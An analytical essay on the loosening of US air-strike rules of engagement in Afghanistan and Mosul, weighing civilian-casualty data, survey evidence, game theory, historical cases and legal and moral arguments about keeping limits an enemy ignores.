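In Afghanistan, both the course of the war and the change of president contributed to the looser rules. An American official told The New York Times that Nicholson had asked for the new rules, and commanders had wanted more freedom since the Taliban began gaining ground after 2014. Obama gave them part of what they wanted in June 2016, when he let US forces support ordinary Afghan troops if this would have a "strategic" effect. Trump promised in August 2017 to "lift restrictions and expand authorities", and let Mattis change the rules as he saw fit. Nicholson would probably have made his request to any president, but Trump was much readier to grant it.

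The 2017 policy on strikes outside war zones depended more on the change of president than the other rule changes did, because it dealt with how closely the White House should supervise the armed forces and the CIA.

A new president can also loosen the rules in practice without rewriting them, because officers who expect support from above will approve more strikes. Hal Brands, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Washington Times in March 2017 that the Trump team had "opened the aperture" by signalling more willingness to approve risky strikes. The opposite happened under McChrystal, when some officers refused to approve fire that his directive allowed because they feared an inquiry.

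### The case for loosening

Officials argued first that the old procedures were too slow. The Mosul Study Group's *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force*, a US Army study, found that planned strikes took as long as six to eight weeks to process and approve. RAND found that ISIS learned to move its facilities every two weeks in areas under attack. A mortar crew can leave in minutes. Tactical Directive 1 helped against mortars but did little for planned strikes, so commanders in Mosul had to invent a faster process for those, which took one or two days.

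They also wanted to use the aircraft they already had. In the second ten months of the war against ISIS, the share of missions that returned without dropping a weapon fell from 74% to 43%. RAND attributes the drop partly to looser rules, along with better intelligence and the start of serious fighting on the ground.

The argument about partner forces is harder to assess. The Associated Press reported that Iraqi troops advanced faster after December 2016 and at first lost fewer men. But the coalition was also blasting craters in the roads to stop car bombs and attacking the places where ISIS built them, and bad weather had hampered air support earlier in the battle. Mattis told Congress that Afghan units with American or NATO advisers won, while those without them often did not. But the advisers had been working with Afghanistan's special forces, who were its best troops anyway.

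Finally, Townsend argued that a faster war would reduce civilian suffering. In a briefing (Department of Defense, 2017), he described reports that ISIS was shooting people who tried to leave Mosul. Iraqi troops had also reported finding 70 hostages in two houses rigged with explosives. He said "the best and fastest way to end this human suffering" was to liberate the cities quickly. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* traces this idea to Francis Lieber, a theorist of the American Civil War era who held that "sharp wars are brief", but objects that fiercer wars are not necessarily shorter.

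Townsend's argument is serious for Mosul, where every week of delay left civilians under a force that was murdering them. But it justifies looser rules only if ending the battle sooner saved more people than the extra strikes killed, and civilian deaths rose steeply in the west of the city. The argument is much weaker for Afghanistan, where the Taliban were not trapped in a city and no general could say how many months the new rules would save. The war there continued for almost four more years and ended in a Taliban victory.

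## What happened to civilians after the loosening

By the UN's count, international air strikes killed 127 Afghan civilians in 2016 and 546 in 2019, an increase of 330%. In *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* (2020), Neta Crawford, a political scientist who co-directed the Costs of War project at Brown University, blames the looser rules of 2017 for the rise. The US military rejected her study the day after it appeared.

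Crawford also reports that civilian deaths caused by all pro-government forces, Afghan and foreign, rose by 95%. That figure includes deaths from raids and shelling as well as air strikes. It compares the yearly average for 2017 to 2019, which Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose* gives as 1,134, with the average for the previous ten years. The project's website wrongly describes the 95% as a rise in deaths from US and allied air strikes.

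The 95% figure is calculated correctly. The yearly totals in UNAMA's *Afghanistan Protection of Civilians Report 2020*, with older UN figures for 2007 and 2008, average 582 deaths a year for the earlier decade. But the figure is poor evidence about strike rules, because most of the rise from the decade's low point came before Mattis dropped the proximity requirement. Pro-government forces killed 324 civilians in 2012 and 905 in 2016. The total then fell to 745 in 2017 because fewer civilians died in ground fighting.

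Raids also account for nearly half of the increase in 2018. Search operations by pro-government forces killed 79 civilians in 2017 and 284 in 2018. Most of the raiders came from Afghan paramilitary units that the CIA supported, according to Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network in *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes*. American rules on air strikes did not govern these raids. The 330% figure is much more relevant to the effect of loosening those rules because it covers only international air strikes.

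### The American count

The US military counted far fewer civilian deaths than outside monitors did. The Pentagon counted 132 across all its wars in 2019, 22 of them in Iraq and Syria, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. military killed 132 civilians in wars last year, Pentagon says* (2020). That leaves at most 110 for Afghanistan, where the UN attributed 559 deaths to international forces, 546 of them from air strikes. The gap was proportionally wider in Iraq and Syria, where the monitoring group Airwars estimated that the US-led coalition killed between 416 and 1,030 civilians in the first half of the year.

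The UN and the US military disagreed partly about who was a civilian. In 2017 international forces announced that they could attack the drug trade where it earned the Taliban enough money, and on 5 May 2019 US aircraft bombed alleged drug laboratories in Farah and Nimroz provinces. *Afghanistan* (2019), a joint report by UNAMA and the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), rejected the legal theory, holding that laboratories and their workers do not become lawful targets by contributing money to a war. The UN could therefore count a dead laboratory worker as a civilian while the US counted the same person as a legitimate target, however carefully each investigated.

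They also relied on different evidence. UNAMA interviews survivors and relatives, and it asked NATO to comment on the strikes it attributed to international forces. After a strike in Kunduz province in July 2018, the US military only eventually accepted that civilians had died.

UNAMA's count is probably closer to the truth, but even if it isn't, the 330% rise holds as long as UNAMA counted the same way in 2016 and 2019. If its total includes drug workers whom the old rules had protected, some of the rise reflects a new kind of target, which was also a result of the loosening.

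*US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reported that Colonel Sonny Leggett, a US military spokesman, called Crawford's analysis "one-sided" and said it relied on "disputed data" and ignored civilians killed by the Taliban and ISIS. Insurgents did cause most civilian casualties in Afghanistan, but that doesn't affect whether American strikes were killing more people than before. Leggett himself also cited the UN's finding that casualties from US air strikes had "all but ceased" since February 2020.

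### Deaths per weapon

Civilian deaths can rise because aircraft drop more bombs or because each bomb kills more civilians. Crawford's charts include the number of weapons US aircraft released each year, so readers can separate the two causes.

| Year | Weapons released | Civilian deaths from international air strikes | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,337 | 127 | 9.5 |
| 2017 | 4,361 | 154 | 3.5 |
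| 2018 | 7,362 | 393 | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 7,423 | 546 | 7.4 |

Between 2016 and 2019, weapons released rose 5.6-fold and deaths rose 4.3-fold, so deaths per weapon fell by 23%. On this comparison, extra bombing accounts for the whole increase in deaths. At the 2016 rate, the weapons released in 2019 would have killed about 705 people.

The result is very different if the comparison starts in 2017. From 2017 to 2019, the number of weapons released rose by 70% and deaths per weapon doubled. At the 2017 rate, the weapons released in 2019 would have killed about 262 people, fewer than half as many as actually died. From 2018 to 2019, deaths rose by 39%, although aircraft released only 61 more weapons.

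The better baseline for the proximity requirement is 2017, because most of that year's strikes took place under it. Mattis announced its end in October, before anyone had issued the order. The better baseline for President Trump's approach to the war as a whole is 2016. Neither ratio is very stable, because two or three more or fewer strikes with many civilian deaths would have changed it a lot. UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2018) traces the deaths to 39 international air operations in 2016 and 50 in 2017, four of which killed more than ten civilians each.

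UNAMA also recorded 42 deaths in 2017 from air strikes that it could not attribute to either the Afghan Air Force or international forces. Adding all of them to the international total would raise the 2017 ratio to 4.5, still well below the figure for 2019.

The US military defended itself with the same kind of calculation. A spokesman told Army Times (*UN report*, 2018) that aircraft had dropped "300 percent more" weapons in 2017 than in the previous year, and that civilian casualties had not risen nearly as fast. The actual increase in weapons was 226%, but he was right about the casualties. UNAMA agreed that the lower ratio of casualties to weapons suggested better targeting and protection of civilians, though it was alarmed that air strikes by all forces had killed 114 children, up from 78. By the spokesman's measure, the US military's record worsened in each of the next two years, when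 deaths rose faster than the number of weapons dropped.

The ratio of civilian deaths to weapons can rise without crews becoming less careful, because some targets are riskier than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 bombs dropped on fighters in open country kill one civilian on average, and 100 dropped on village compounds kill 15. With the same level of care, the ratio is 3.8 deaths per 100 bombs if a fifth of them hit compounds, and 8 if half do. The ratio also depends on the number of bombs per strike, since a second bomb on an empty building adds a weapon but no deaths. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that after 2017 American bombing became both heavier and more dangerous to civilians per bomb. It does not establish whether the cause was worse checks or riskier targets.

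### The strikes behind the figures

According to Clark, UNAMA linked the rise in 2018 to the extra forces that arrived in late 2017 and to the end of the proximity requirement. The timing fits, but some of the strikes UNAMA described would have met that requirement.

During a July 2018 operation in Kunduz, Afghan soldiers accompanied by international troops came under fire and shot back at a compound with guns and then mortars. A member of the family inside phoned a local police commander for help getting out. A jet bombed the corner of the compound where the family was sheltering, then the house itself. The strike killed 14 women and children, and the family's only survivor was an injured baby. Friendly forces were close by and in contact with the enemy, so the proximity requirement would not have prevented the strike. McChrystal's directive might have prevented it, because it told troops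 to consider withdrawing before they bombed a house.

UNAMA was particularly concerned about air strikes supporting Afghan special forces on search operations, which also took place near friendly troops. Mattis's decision to send advisers down to Afghan battalions may have mattered more for these strikes than the proximity requirement, because it gave more units access to American aircraft, though the decision attracted much less criticism.

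Other strikes look more like those the old rule was meant to stop. Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported that in September 2019 a US drone strike aimed at militants killed 32 people harvesting pine nuts in eastern Afghanistan. But the rule might have made no difference if the crew thought it was attacking ISIS, because US forces could already strike ISIS more freely than the Taliban.

### Other reasons for the rise

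The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak of the surge and about 12,000 in early 2020. A smaller ground force relies more on aircraft, whatever its rules of engagement. The difference in troop numbers weakens Crawford's comparison with the decade before 2017, but it explains little of the jump after 2016, since Washington sent more troops in late 2017.

Bombing was also a bargaining tool. UNAMA noted that violence in 2019 rose and fell with progress in the US-Taliban talks in Doha, and that international forces carried out an intense air campaign in the first half of the year. In those six months, Afghan government and US operations killed more civilians than the Taliban did, for the first time, according to Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan*. Crawford describes the thinking as "when you put the thumbscrews on people, they'll capitulate", and treats the looser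 rules and the pressure campaign as parts of one policy. That seems right, because a president who wanted to bomb the Taliban into a deal could have ordered more strikes under the old rules, but would have run short of permitted targets sooner.

The United States and the Taliban signed an agreement on 29 February 2020, and civilian deaths from international air strikes fell to 89 for the year, nearly all of them before 17 February. This political decision reduced the bombing itself, whatever the targeting rules still allowed. The Pentagon stopped publishing its monthly strike figures after the deal, so it is unclear whether deaths per weapon also fell.

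The Afghan Air Force grew throughout this period. Its strikes killed 99 civilians in 2017, 115 in 2019 and 234 in 2020, when it took over much of the work from American aircraft. These deaths are included in Crawford's 95% figure but not in her 330% figure. Americans had trained and equipped the Afghan pilots, but American rules of engagement did not bind them. Torek Farhadi, a former adviser to the Afghan government, told Gul that the Afghan strikes were "carried out blindly with low skill", often on tips that came out of tribal rivalries. Leggett defended the pilots as careful. If Farhadi was right, handing the air war to a partner can harm civilians even when the United States is bombing less.

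### East and west Mosul

In Iraq, Krick and colleagues instead studied the question by asking people who had lived through the battle of Mosul. In March 2018, about eight months after the battle ended, Iraqi interviewers carried out a household survey of 1,458 randomly chosen residents. The researchers combined the answers with longer interviews and with satellite images from August 2017, in which UN analysts had identified 19,888 damaged structures.

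The Tigris divides the city, and Iraqi forces took the east between October 2016 and January 2017 and the west between February and July 2017. The study compares people on the two banks who were similar in characteristics such as age, education, income and earlier treatment by ISIS. Those in the west were eight percentage points more likely to report that the battle had killed a member of their household. The satellite images also showed more destruction there.

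The true difference in deaths may have been larger, because the survey missed any households in which everyone had died, as well as families who had fled and not come back.

Interviewers asked residents how likely the Iraqi army, Federal Police and Counter-Terrorism Service each were to kill innocent civilians, on a four-point scale from "very likely" (1) to "very unlikely" (4). The comparison covers 987 people and excludes, among others, those who were away from the city during the battle.

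| | East Mosul | West Mosul |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism Service | 3.77 | 3.60 |
| Army | 3.77 | 3.54 |
| Federal Police | 3.72 | 3.47 |
| Average of the three | 3.75 | 3.54 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and neighbourhoods, the gap in the average was about 0.17 points, which is fairly small. Residents on both sides answered near the favourable end of the scale. But the gap was still between 0.15 and 0.17 points when the researchers also adjusted for deaths and injuries in the household and damage to the home. People in the west thought worse of the Iraqi forces even if they had suffered no more than similar people in the east.

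The researchers conclude that civilians judge a force by how and why it fights as well as by what it does to them personally. In their interviews, several residents said that much of the harm in the west was avoidable, because the coalition could have let ISIS fighters escape into the desert instead of trapping them in the Old City. Compensating the victims of a strike will therefore probably not repair the force's reputation with their neighbours.

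### Why the survey cannot isolate the rules

Tactical Directive 1 was one of four changes between the two halves of the battle. It let some advisers order strikes without going through a strike cell. The Counter-Terrorism Service had lost so many men that the less disciplined Federal Police did much of the fighting in the west. Iraqi forces used more artillery, rockets and other weapons that damage a wide area, partly because the streets were narrower. The coalition also changed its aim from wearing ISIS down to surrounding and annihilating it.

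Everyone in the west experienced all four, so the study can measure only their combined effect, as the researchers acknowledge. The survey would have found the same eight-point difference in households reporting a death whether the directive or the police had caused all of it. Surveying more people would not help separate the effects. The researchers would need some neighbourhoods where the rule changed and the troops did not, or the reverse.

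The effects of the changes may have depended on one another. A Federal Police colonel said his men called in air strikes on snipers without knowing who was in the buildings, and that "entire families were likely killed." A faster approval process is much more dangerous when the people making the requests do not check for families. The same directive might have done little harm if the Counter-Terrorism Service had been on the ground instead.

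Townsend issued the directive on 26 December 2016, about a month before the fighting in the east ended, so the Counter-Terrorism Service fought there under both the old rule and the new one. Comparing the eastern neighbourhoods it took before and after that date would partly address the problem, because the troops and the side of the river would be the same. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the coalition reorganised the offensive in other ways that December. The published analysis instead treats the whole of the east as a single group.

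The survey question is also only indirectly related to the rule. It was about Iraqi forces, but the directive gave authority to American advisers, and the coalition carried out the strikes. The interviewers also asked about the US military, but the researchers left those answers out of their main analysis.

### Whether the looser rules achieved their military aims

Townsend had feared that the Mosul offensive would stall, but it did not, and Iraq declared victory over ISIS in December 2017. Nobody can know whether the offensive would have failed under the old approval process, which still handled most strikes after the directive. The east took about three months to capture and the west about five, so the looser rules did not obviously speed up the battle. However, the west was harder to fight in, and the coalition had chosen to leave ISIS no way out. An Iraqi commander said the following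 year that "we should have let ISIS escape."

Krick and colleagues cite estimates that the battle killed at least 11,000 civilians and 8,200 members of the Iraqi forces. Those totals cannot show whether the directive saved Iraqi soldiers, because that would require casualty figures from before and after December 2016, adjusted for the amount of fighting in each period.

Mattis's immediate aim in Afghanistan was to use American air power more fully, and the number of weapons released rose by 69% in 2018. The larger aim was to push the Taliban into a settlement. They signed one with the United States in February 2020 and began talks with the Afghan government that September, so supporters of the bombing can say it worked. Crawford thinks such campaigns do little but stiffen the enemy's will to resist, and compares this one to Korea and Vietnam. The civilian deaths may also have provoked some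 additional attacks, as they did in 2009 and 2010.

The February agreement is weak evidence for either view. It committed the United States to withdraw, which the Taliban had wanted all along, so they had good reason to sign whether or not the bombing had hurt them. The bombing did not secure a lasting settlement between the Taliban and the Afghan government, which fell within eighteen months of the agreement.

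## The argument that a force cannot afford limits its enemy ignores

The Taliban killed civilians deliberately, and ISIS reportedly shot people for trying to leave Mosul. The Americans fighting them had to estimate civilian deaths before a strike and sometimes wait for a general's approval. Many soldiers and politicians found it absurd and dangerous to follow limits the enemy ignored. The nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had already written that if one side uses force without compunction while the other refrains, "the first will gain the upper hand". People now make the same argument about the limits AI suppliers place on their models.

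The argument has four premises:

1. The enemy ignores the limit, and will go on ignoring it whatever the force does.
2. Keeping the limit costs the force some military advantage.
3. The cost is large for what is at stake in the war.
4. Keeping the limit brings no gain that makes up for the cost.

If all four are true, dropping the limit looks prudent, at least before considering law and morality. The first two are usually the easiest to establish, but they are not enough to justify dropping it.

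### A payoff example

Suppose two armies can each keep or drop a limit on bombing towns. An army gains 3 points of military advantage if it drops the limit and loses 5 if its enemy does. The table shows one army's score, using invented numbers. The last row is for a different kind of war, in which villagers give a force that spares them help worth 4 points.

| The army's choice | Enemy keeps the limit | Enemy ignores the limit |
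|---|---|---|
| Drop the limit | +3 | −2 |
| Keep it, with no help from villagers | 0 | −5 |
| Keep it, with help from villagers | +4 | −1 |

Without the villagers' help, an army scores 3 points more by dropping the limit, whatever the enemy does, and it gets the worst score in the table if it alone keeps the limit. Yet both armies do better if they both keep the limit (0 each) than if they both drop it (−2 each). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

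Fear of the enemy's reply can still hold both armies back. Suppose each score covers one month. An army that bombs towns in January gains 3 points. If the enemy replies in kind from February, the army loses 2 points a month and by the end of March is worse off than if it had held back. But if the enemy was already bombing towns, the army has no such reply to fear, and it loses 3 points every month it holds back.

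The villagers' help reverses the result. Keeping the limit now scores 4 instead of 3 against a restrained enemy, and −1 instead of −2 against an unrestrained one. The army therefore gains by keeping the limit even if the enemy doesn't.

The enemy's conduct therefore matters less than the argument implies. The army loses 5 points to enemy bombing whether or not it bombs back, so that loss is a reason to retaliate only if retaliation would make the enemy stop. When the enemy ignores the limit, the army loses one reason to keep it, the fear of starting something worse. But dropping the limit is still worthwhile only if the military advantage is larger than the gain from restraint.

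But an enemy can exploit a limit and so increase the disadvantage of keeping it. Fighters who know that the other side will not bomb occupied houses have a good reason to shoot from them. Mark Osiel's *The End of Reciprocity* (2009), a study of how the United States should fight Al Qaeda, calls this moral hazard, because the rule protects the fighters from the consequences of their own conduct. If the advantage of dropping the limit rose from 3 points to 5 because fighters hid among civilians, the villagers' help would no longer make up for it.

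### Whether the enemy's conduct is fixed

In wars between states, each side's conduct usually depends partly on the other's. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, found this in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and extended the work in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). His data cover interstate wars from 1899 to 1991 and contain ratings of each side's conduct toward each enemy on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Of 947 ratings, 41% were full compliance with the law of war, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

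Opponents tended to behave alike. In a comparison of 1,066 cases, the two sides' conduct was rated at the same level 54% of the time and within one level 93% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to most ratings being in the top two levels. If the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, we would still expect about 32% to match and 74% to be within one level. The link is still substantial, and it remained when Morrow adjusted for other influences, such as the intensity of the war.

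Reciprocity was between 28% and 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Even then, if an enemy's compliance fell three levels, from full to none, a state's own compliance fell by only about one level.

Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is because any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian. A government therefore cannot easily tell whether an atrocity was enemy policy or the act of undisciplined troops, and may retaliate for something the enemy never ordered. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) were more pessimistic about treaties. *Covenants Without the Sword* examined interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians.

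A state can also keep a limit against one enemy and drop it against another in the same war. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, repeats Morrow's figures that about 4% of captured soldiers from Western powers died in German prison camps in the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Morrow points out that Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. Nazi ideology, which treated Slavs as subhuman, explains the difference at least as well.

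Morrow's results help critics of restraint in one respect. He looked for cases where one side complied well while the other frequently committed major violations. In most of them, the compliant side had little ability to retaliate. It consciously chose not to retaliate in only seven cases, all of which concerned the treatment of wounded soldiers. Governments evidently dislike one-sided restraint, though this does not prove that it would have harmed them.

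These studies cover the law of war and wars between states. Reciprocity is less likely to protect a rule that is stricter than the law, because the enemy has to know about the rule before it can respond. ISAF, for example, kept the exact conditions of its directives secret.

### Submarines and gas in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit submarine warfare and poison gas. The United States dropped the submarine rules on its first day in the Second World War, while the ban on gas largely held on European battlefields.

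The submarine rules came from a naval treaty of 1930, and a protocol of November 1936 restated them. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties. Submarines were not allowed to sink a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was near. In a telegram of March 1936, Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, described the United States, Britain and Japan as "expressly committed" to the rules.

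On 7 December 1941, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific Fleet received orders to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, a French account, cites historian Joel Holwitt's finding that the order followed an existing Navy plan and did not come directly from President Roosevelt. The Navy therefore did not wait to see whether Japanese submarines would obey the rules.

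Obeying the protocol would have been very dangerous for submarines, because they had to surface to give a warning and were most vulnerable there. Thomas C. Sanger, writing about the German sinking of the liner *Athenia*, calls the protocol's requirements "totally impractical" for this reason. The United States also had less to fear than Japan if both sides attacked merchant ships without warning, because Japan is a group of islands and could not fight for long without merchant ships.

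It was also hard to say which ships the rules protected. Britain armed merchant ships, ordered them to report submarines they sighted and, from October 1939, told them to ram U-boats if possible. The Nuremberg judges declined to hold the German admiral Karl Dönitz guilty for his submarine campaign against armed British merchant ships, but they treated the sinking of neutral ships as a separate question, according to the judgment text reproduced by PHDN.

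The United States gained little from its decision at first because the Navy had abandoned the limit before it had a torpedo that worked. Holwitt, in *Execute Against Japan*, describes torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded too soon or reached the target and failed to explode. The campaign did eventually do enormous damage to Japan's economy.

In the First World War, both sides persuaded themselves that they needed gas because it would kill more of the enemy and therefore win the war (NDU Press, 2020). One British inventor calculated that his device, if mass-produced, would cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each. Armies used vast quantities of gas, but it did not decide the war.

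In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas in its camps, but the armies in Europe hardly used it against each other. The Western Allies planned to use it only if the enemy did so first, according to *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a EuropeNow review of a history by Marion Girard Dorsey. The reviewer presumes that the risk of retaliation deterred the Axis. Italian and Japanese conduct supports this. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it in China, where neither victim could retaliate with gas, but both governments held back against enemies that were able to.

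Germany also had other reasons not to use chemical weapons. Legro (2000) writes that many of its newest agents were not ready when the war began. Germany then won quickly with ordinary weapons and ran short of raw materials. It therefore gave up much less by keeping the ban than the United States would have by keeping the submarine rules.

A gas attack was also easier to interpret than a submarine attack. As Morrow notes, soldiers can use chemical weapons only if their commanders issue them, so each government could assume that a large gas attack was enemy policy. A submarine captain had to judge through a periscope whether a ship was armed, and could easily be wrong. Central control of the shells worked much like a hardware block, since troops who had no gas could not disobey the order against using it. But it did not restrain the government, which could release the shells whenever it chose.

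Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. In the terms of the payoff example, though, a first user of gas could expect a modest advantage and painful retaliation, while the US Navy could expect a large advantage and weak retaliation.

### How large the cost is, and who thinks it worth paying

In *Fear, Hope, and War*, an unpublished draft, Belanger (2014) found that states that complied with the law of war more than their enemies did tended to get better outcomes. Clausewitz had assumed that the gentler side loses. Belanger tested that assumption using 222 pairings of opponents in 48 wars from Morrow's data. The pattern held for eight of the nine subjects examined, all except armistices. Belanger suggests that decent treatment gives enemy soldiers a reason to surrender and neutral countries a reason to stay neutral.

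The causation may also run the other way, because Morrow found that states comply less when they are losing. Belanger's result is therefore weak evidence that compliance helps states win wars, though it makes it harder to claim that compliance generally causes them to lose.

Governments often take the opposite view when a war is going badly. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) analysed interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and identified two main reasons why states deliberately make civilians suffer. Some want to annex territory and get rid of the people living there. Others are desperate, and hope that attacking civilians will let them keep fighting with bearable losses and force the enemy to give up. Downes's case study of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which Belanger says caused hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths.

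In a later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes finds that democracies in desperate circumstances are especially likely to target civilians. He attributes American restraint in the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 partly to quick victories over much weaker opponents, and he is not sure the United States would show the same restraint against a stronger enemy.

If Downes is right, a state's own losses do more than its enemy's crimes to make it break its limits. The pattern in Mosul was similar, though loosening a strike rule is a much milder step than starving a country. General Townsend changed the approval rules in response to Iraqi losses, although ISIS had been just as cruel a year earlier.

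Public opinion is unlikely to stop a government that makes this choice. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested how Americans would react to a dilemma like the one the US faced in 1945. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample an invented news story in which Iran attacked a US warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would likely kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

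About 60% of survey respondents said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians, or 100 for each soldier saved, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). A larger share would approve of a conventional attack designed to kill 100,000 civilians. Most supporters of the nuclear strike said the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government.

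Respondents could approve of the president's decision without preferring it themselves. According to War on the Rocks, when respondents chose for themselves, they preferred the strikes that killed 100,000 people to the ground offensive, but preferred the ground offensive to killing two million. A president who had already made the decision could therefore count on more support than the public's own preferences would suggest.

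People answer differently when a question leaves out the soldiers. Mahoning Matters reported that in a Pew Research Center poll before the 80th anniversary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, only 35% of Americans said the bombings were justified. In August 1945, 85% had approved.

The experiment probably understates the pressure of a real war, as Sagan and Valentino say, because no respondent had a son being sent to fight in Iran. But it also gave respondents a figure for the number of soldiers at risk, which real debates lack. In Afghanistan nobody could establish how many deaths the directive caused, so each side could choose the number that suited it.

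### Counterinsurgency and war between major powers

In a counterinsurgency, an army that depends on the villagers can gain from restraint even though the enemy may well ignore every limit and is unlikely to change in response. McChrystal made this case for the 2009 directive. But the gain seems to have been small in Afghanistan and short-lived in Iraq.

Civilian goodwill matters much less in a conventional war between states. Felter and Shapiro give the example of British soldiers in the First World War who might have thrown a grenade into a cellar without warning the French family inside. The deaths would have been tragic but would hardly have affected the war's outcome.

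The US Army was already planning on this basis before the war in Afghanistan ended. Defense One reports that the Army's field manual for large-scale combat mentioned noncombatants five times in 366 pages, down from 21 times in the 2008 edition. An army that expects to win or lose in the first engagement can easily see time spent preventing civilian harm as a vulnerability.

An enemy that is a major power has its own cities, ships and captured soldiers to protect, and it can retaliate. A force that shows restraint may therefore benefit because the enemy holds back too, even if the civilians on the battlefield can offer nothing in return. Insurgents often ignore such limits, but it is much less certain that a major power will, and a force that abandons its own limits too early can lead the enemy to do the same.

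ISIS had no interest in matching its enemy's restraint, and it also held cities, governed territory and used heavy artillery. Townsend said it was organised more like a conventional army than an insurgency. The argument for dropping limits was about as strong in Mosul as it is likely to be in any war short of a fight for national survival. Even there, the Iraqi forces seem to have lost some goodwill because of the harsher fighting in the west of the city, and they had to go on policing Mosul afterwards.

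### What the law says when one side cheats

The law of war once reflected part of this argument. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) traces today's rules to a system in which a state owed nothing to an enemy that had not accepted the same obligations, and could suspend its own obligations if the enemy broke them. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Osiel quotes, thought it impossible to imagine a war in which the rules bound only one side and benefited only the other.

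Most states have since rejected that view where the protection of civilians is concerned. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, bans reprisals against civilians. It also provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. A family living next to a Taliban position has broken no rule, so the law does not let an army punish the family for what the Taliban did.

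The United States has not ratified the protocol, and Osiel says it has persistently objected to a customary ban on reprisals against civilians. Peeler, in a dissertation on the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, also finds many places where reciprocity is still expected. But a reprisal in the legal sense is a specific response meant to make the enemy obey the law again, so even on the American view it gives an army no general permission to fight as its enemy does.

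None of this prevents a commander from loosening a restrictive rule. A commander may lawfully raise a casualty cut-off because the enemy is brutal, provided each strike is still lawful, so supporters of the lower cut-off have to defend it on other grounds.

Osiel looks for reasons to show restraint towards Al Qaeda, which was never going to repay it. He considers the views that fairness requires both sides to fight under the same restrictions and that only tit-for-tat can enforce the law, and accepts that neither kind of reciprocity would support restraint in this case. His own argument rests partly on the professional honour of soldiers and partly on what he calls diffuse reciprocity. The United States benefits from a world in which most governments trust the law of war, and it helps to maintain that trust by keeping limits even against an enemy that ignores them.

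He gives the example of George Washington, who told the British that he would retaliate for their brutal treatment of American prisoners. Washington then ordered his officers to treat 221 captured British soldiers humanely.

Diffuse reciprocity is a sensible reason for a government to keep its limits, but a weak one for a platoon under fire. The benefit is spread over many countries and years, and nobody can say how much of it would come from refusing any one air strike.

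Michael Walzer's exception for imminent catastrophe, which Arkin's group used to justify an override in their robot, allows a force to set aside even the legal minimum. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he called such a situation a "supreme emergency" and required that defeat mean an exceptional kind of disaster. His example is Britain's bombing of German cities when Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany. He thought the emergency had ended long before the heaviest bombing, which he condemned.

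Walzer's standard for a supreme emergency is deliberately hard to meet. Losing in Afghanistan was a disaster for many Afghans but did not threaten the survival of any ISAF member. A government does not need a supreme emergency to relax a rule that is stricter than the law, but his account is a useful check on politicians who describe every war as existential.

### How much risk soldiers should accept

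Walzer thinks the British soldiers at the cellar door had to shout a warning, even though a German hiding below might then have shot first. The soldiers were putting the family in danger, so they had to accept some extra danger themselves to reduce the family's.

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, came closer to a moral version of the argument against keeping limits that an enemy ignores. They held that terrorists who operate among civilians are responsible when soldiers fighting them harm those civilians. Walzer and Avishai Margalit, another philosopher, attacked this position in May 2009, a few months after a war in Gaza. South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009) quotes a passage in which they said the position amounted to putting the safety of "our" soldiers above that of "their" civilians, and eroded the distinction between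 combatants and noncombatants. They proposed that an army should take as much care around enemy civilians as it would around its own.

Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that this misdescribed their view. They held that a state is responsible for everyone in territory under its effective control, citizen or not. Elsewhere, they argued, an army must try to reduce harm to civilians, as Israel had done with leaflets and more than 150,000 telephone warnings. Once it has made those efforts, it has no justification for endangering its troops to protect civilians who remain. They described a conscript as a "citizen in uniform" and said the state owes him a reason for risking his life.

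They also thought Margalit and Walzer's rule would have unacceptable consequences. No democracy accepts collateral damage when it polices its own citizens, so an army that had to treat enemy civilians the same way could hardly fight at all, and terrorists would have every reason to hide among those civilians.

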